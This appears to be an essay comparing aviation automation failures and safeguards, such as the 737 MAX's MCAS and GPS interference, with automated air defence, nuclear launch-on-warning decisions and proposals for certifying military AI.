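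The practical advice is to assume that an intruder will get in and to design the system so that the intruder cannot cause the loss. The design problem is the same whether an operator enters a launch command by mistake or is tricked into it by an enemy. In Leveson's fictional missile defence system, a "fire disable" command cancels "fire enable" if the suspected threat turns out to be friendly, but the two commands travel on different channels. If "fire enable" is delayed, the launch station may receive it after "fire disable" and be left ready to fire at a friend. A busy network or an enemy who slowed that channel could cause the delay. Numbering the commands so that the station obeys the latest one sent would deal with both.

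This reply is right about remedies that limit harm. The repaired MCAS moves only once per event, which helps whatever caused the false reading. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Hunt he wants software that filters out implausible jumps in position and time, warning systems that do not retain false positions, and a way to isolate the GPS receiver from the rest of the aircraft. These measures would also help against a faulty receiver.

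The aviation comparison is less convincing for remedies that detect errors. Designers choose checks to catch likely faults, but an opponent will look for an input that passes them. Leveson's method can identify a dangerous command and the false belief that would produce it, but it doesn't estimate how often someone will try to create that belief or address their incentives for doing so. Militaries can therefore adopt aviation's limits on automation's authority with some confidence, but its voting and plausibility checks need new testing by people trying to defeat them.

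### How sure the system must be

The earlier rule for weighing the two errors can be rearranged as a threshold for *p*, the chance that the threat is real. With *F* as the cost of acting wrongly and *M* as the cost of wrongly holding back, acting does less expected harm when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so any unit will do. The costs below are illustrative.

| Decision | *F* | *M* | Act only if the chance of a real threat exceeds |
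|---|---|---|---|
| Fire a defensive interceptor | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Fire the same interceptor with airliners nearby | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Launch nuclear missiles on warning | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| The same, if nearly all retaliatory forces would survive | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| The same, if few would survive | 100 | 25 | 80% |

A crew that expects to lose a barracks if it waits should fire on fairly weak evidence, but a leader deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles on a warning needs to be nearly certain. In the nuclear case, *M* covers only what the country loses by waiting, because launching would do little to stop warheads already in flight. When more retaliatory forces would survive, such as submarines at sea, *M* is smaller and the threshold is higher.

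Aircraft functions fall at different points on this scale. For MCAS, *M* was tiny, while *F* was the loss of the aircraft. By this measure the original MCAS needed almost as much certainty as a nuclear launch, yet Boeing let it act on readings from one vane. Auto GCAS is closer to the interceptor, since a needless climb does little harm and a failure to climb when needed can kill the pilot.

Reaching 99 percent is hard when real attacks are rare. Suppose leaders put the chance that an attack is under way at 1 in 10,000 before any alarm, and each sensor gives a false alarm one time in 1,000. An alarm from one sensor raises the chance to about 9 percent. If two sensors with unrelated faults both report an attack, the chance rises to about 99 percent, roughly the threshold. If a tenth of each sensor's faults have a common cause, it rises to only about 50 percent. A small overlap in the sensors'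 faults can therefore keep their agreement from meeting the threshold, and deception can create an overlap that did not exist in testing.

Nobody can measure *F* and *M* for a nuclear war, which is a serious objection to putting the rule into code. But the conclusion is fairly robust, since raising *M* from 1 to 25 still leaves a threshold of 80 percent. The argument that waiting tempts an enemy to attack affects which policy to announce in peacetime, but not how to respond to an alarm, because by then the enemy has already decided whether to attack.

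The interceptor's threshold also changes within a day. It may be 9 percent over an empty sea and 50 percent or more when an airliner passes, so a fixed figure in the software will sometimes be wrong. Commanders can change modes as the traffic changes, provided they know what each mode does. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the director at battalion headquarters did not know what each mode did.

### What happens if the system does nothing

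MCAS can switch itself off because the aircraft does not need it. Few military systems have a default as good, as this comparison shows.

| System | Default when the data are doubtful | What the default costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired MCAS | Switch off | Lighter control column in rare situations |
| A320 flight protection | Give the pilot direct control | More work, and no protection from a stall |
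| Attacking missile | Abandon the attack | The target survives |
| Air defence battery | Hold fire | The missile may hit the battery or what it defends |
| Nuclear launch on warning | Wait | Some silo missiles may be lost |

The aviation lessons are awkward to apply to a missile-defense battery. If the system hands the decision to its crew, the crew has the same doubtful data and less time, while an airline pilot can often check another instrument. Sudden handovers are hard for pilots too, as they were for the Air France 447 crew, but that aircraft would have stayed up if the crew had done very little. An incoming missile continues toward its target while the battery's crew decides.

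Limiting authority is harder to copy for the same reason. One movement per event is enough for MCAS, but a battery that had to ask for permission after each interceptor might be overwhelmed by a salvo, the situation that best justifies automatic fire. A more workable limit would restrict where the battery may fire automatically, for instance by excluding the corridors that returning aircraft use.

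For weapons without such a deadline, stopping and asking a person is a good default. Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by how much damage it can do before a person corrects it. A fault in a semi-autonomous weapon does limited harm, because the weapon has to wait for the next approval. An autonomous weapon could, in the extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Every weapon of the same type might have the same fault, so they could all fail together.

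Airliners share that weakness, as Airbus's 2025 software problem showed. But airlines could keep their A320s on the ground until engineers had restored the older software, while an army under missile attack can't shut down its air defences for a weekend. When commanders stopped Patriot batteries from firing without specific approval in 2003, the missile defence was, by Hawley's account, out of the fight.

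### Learning from millions of flights

Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million in the five years to 2016. With this many flights, engineers can estimate how often even rare failures happen. If a new function completes 3 million flights without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million flights. The world's airlines make 3 million flights in about a month.

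Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 destroyed friendly aircraft, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 52 percent. Armies make up for the lack of data with exercises and simulations, where they can run thousands of engagements but test only the situations that planners imagined.

Aviation also collects evidence about events that hurt nobody. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which symptoms of GPS interference an aircraft showed and where. Boeing receives the data from the fleet and can look for patterns. A warship could record similar data, and its maker might well receive it. But the navy would hesitate to publish it or share it with other countries, because a list of signals that confuse a radar would help an enemy.

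An opponent also makes old evidence less reliable. A fix for frozen vanes keeps working because ice behaves as it did in 2008, but an enemy who learns about a fix will look for a way round it. A long record of success may therefore reflect tactics that nobody uses any more. Airlines are discovering this with GPS. Faragher is disappointed that manufacturers have not yet fixed some of the GPS problems, and points out that airlines fitted locks to cockpit doors within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

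The difference in openness between aviation and militaries is easily exaggerated. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require, and only 19 percent in Africa. Boeing knew for more than a year that its disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. Militaries, meanwhile, have published some of their investigations, including Britain's inquiry into the Tornado and the US Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg. The larger difference is how often a system operates in real conditions, which more openness would not change.

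### What a nuclear regulator took from the 737 MAX

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has tried to apply the lessons of the MAX to its own field. For NRC's *Boeing 737 Crashes* (2022), its staff asked whether their reviews of digital controls could miss a system like MCAS. They sorted the findings of three of the main official reports on the aircraft into themes such as hazard analysis, training and the delegation of approvals, and compared each theme with their own rules.

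The team found it "challenging" to compare an aircraft's electronics in depth with a reactor's digital protection. It identified no significant gaps in the regulator's own rules. That finding deserves some caution because the regulator was judging itself, and the team said that its members were not experts in aircraft controls and had not interviewed Boeing or the FAA.

The NRC team's recommendations are more useful than its verdict. The team wanted software reviewers, human factors specialists and inspectors to work together from design to installation, and closer oversight of the digital changes that nuclear plants may make without prior approval. It also noted from the Indonesian accident report that Boeing had considered analysing a false angle-of-attack reading from a single source, but left it out because other combinations of failures seemed more severe. The team concluded that any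 new guidance on hazard analysis should explain how to tell when one case really covers another, which is advice that missile designers could use as written.

The team also admitted that its records cover only a small fraction of past digital failures and give no estimate of how likely a failure is. The military faces a more severe version of this problem. In normal operation, a reactor has no enemy forging its readings, and it has a fairly good default, which is to shut down. If the lessons that carried over even to reactors concern how to analyse and review a design, rather than particular technical fixes, weapons designers should expect no more.

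### Certifying military AI

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress adopt an approval system closer to aviation's. Companies would have to show that an AI system was robust, explainable and open to human oversight before the Pentagon awarded a contract. A standard document called a model card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, the system's known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified.

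The group's reason is that modern machine learning's failures are harder to understand than those of the fixed rules in Patriot and Aegis. A trained model can give a confident wrong answer in conditions its training did not cover. The group cites Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images. Its developers trained it on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there.

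A list of forbidden conditions, like the operating limits in an aircraft's manual, is worth borrowing. It would have helped at Dhahran if it had said how many hours a Patriot battery could run. But the list can only include failures that someone has already found. The FAA certified the 737 MAX with the hazard wrongly classified, and an opponent will look for conditions missing from the list. Certifying a weapon before the contract is also too early to cover later changes. Aviation regulators keep issuing orders for as long as an aircraft flies, and a weapon that receives new software or meets new tactics would need the same continuing oversight.

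The other half of the proposal would legally require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven. One of the studies behind this argument is a laboratory experiment on how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them, which is a different task from reading a radar screen.

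Aviation gives a reason to doubt that a few seconds would be enough. Boeing assumed pilots would respond to MCAS in about four seconds, but they didn't because the evidence in front of them was confusing. The group says the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, and the crew still fired. The group calls the delay necessary but insufficient. The exemption would also cover most situations where Patriot and Aegis have shot down friendly aircraft, although the group uses Patriot's record as evidence for the rule.

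The exemption is hard to avoid, however. In five seconds a Scud covers about 8 kilometres.

### When more automation is safer

The essay in Technology and Society compares the machine with real operators, while people who want a person to approve every shot often compare it with an ideal one. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but intelligence officers had supplied the wrong ones, partly because of faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the mistake.

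That target was a building, and planners had time to check it. Moving targets are harder, and the essay cites research showing that soldiers and aircrew under time pressure tend to ignore relevant evidence. In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, trained pilots fired on the helicopters after looking directly at them. A person in the loop is therefore a check that can also fail, sometimes for the same reasons as the machine. An operator who sees only the computer's label provides no independent evidence about the target.

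The essay proposes exercising human control earlier, in two stages. First, senior people would decide which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon recognises those targets better than a person would in similar circumstances. If it does, the essay argues, a military is obliged to use it. A Tomahawk cruise missile attacking a fixed, well-mapped building already meets this standard, but in 2019 no system that had to recognise moving targets by machine learning did. The essay also proposes ending American weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a stronger reason to test honestly.

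Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts much of the case for autonomy, including that machines can sort far more data than analysts can and that a drone can continue its mission after losing its radio link. But it worries that a person would need the same link to stop a mistake, so autonomy is most useful where correcting it is hardest. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because its action is brief, rarely harmful and easy for the pilot to override. The closest match among weapons is an interceptor defending a ship against missiles over empty water, since people react slowly, a wrong shot does little harm and a missed missile may sink the ship. The comparison fails beside a busy air route, where a wrong shot could hit an airliner.

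Trials can measure whether a machine does better than a person, but they have to be fair to both. An operator with a working IFF query and a full radar picture will beat a classifier that has neither, while a classifier tested on clean data will look better than a crew as poorly informed as the Gettysburg's. A useful test would give both the same degraded data and include a team trying to fool them.
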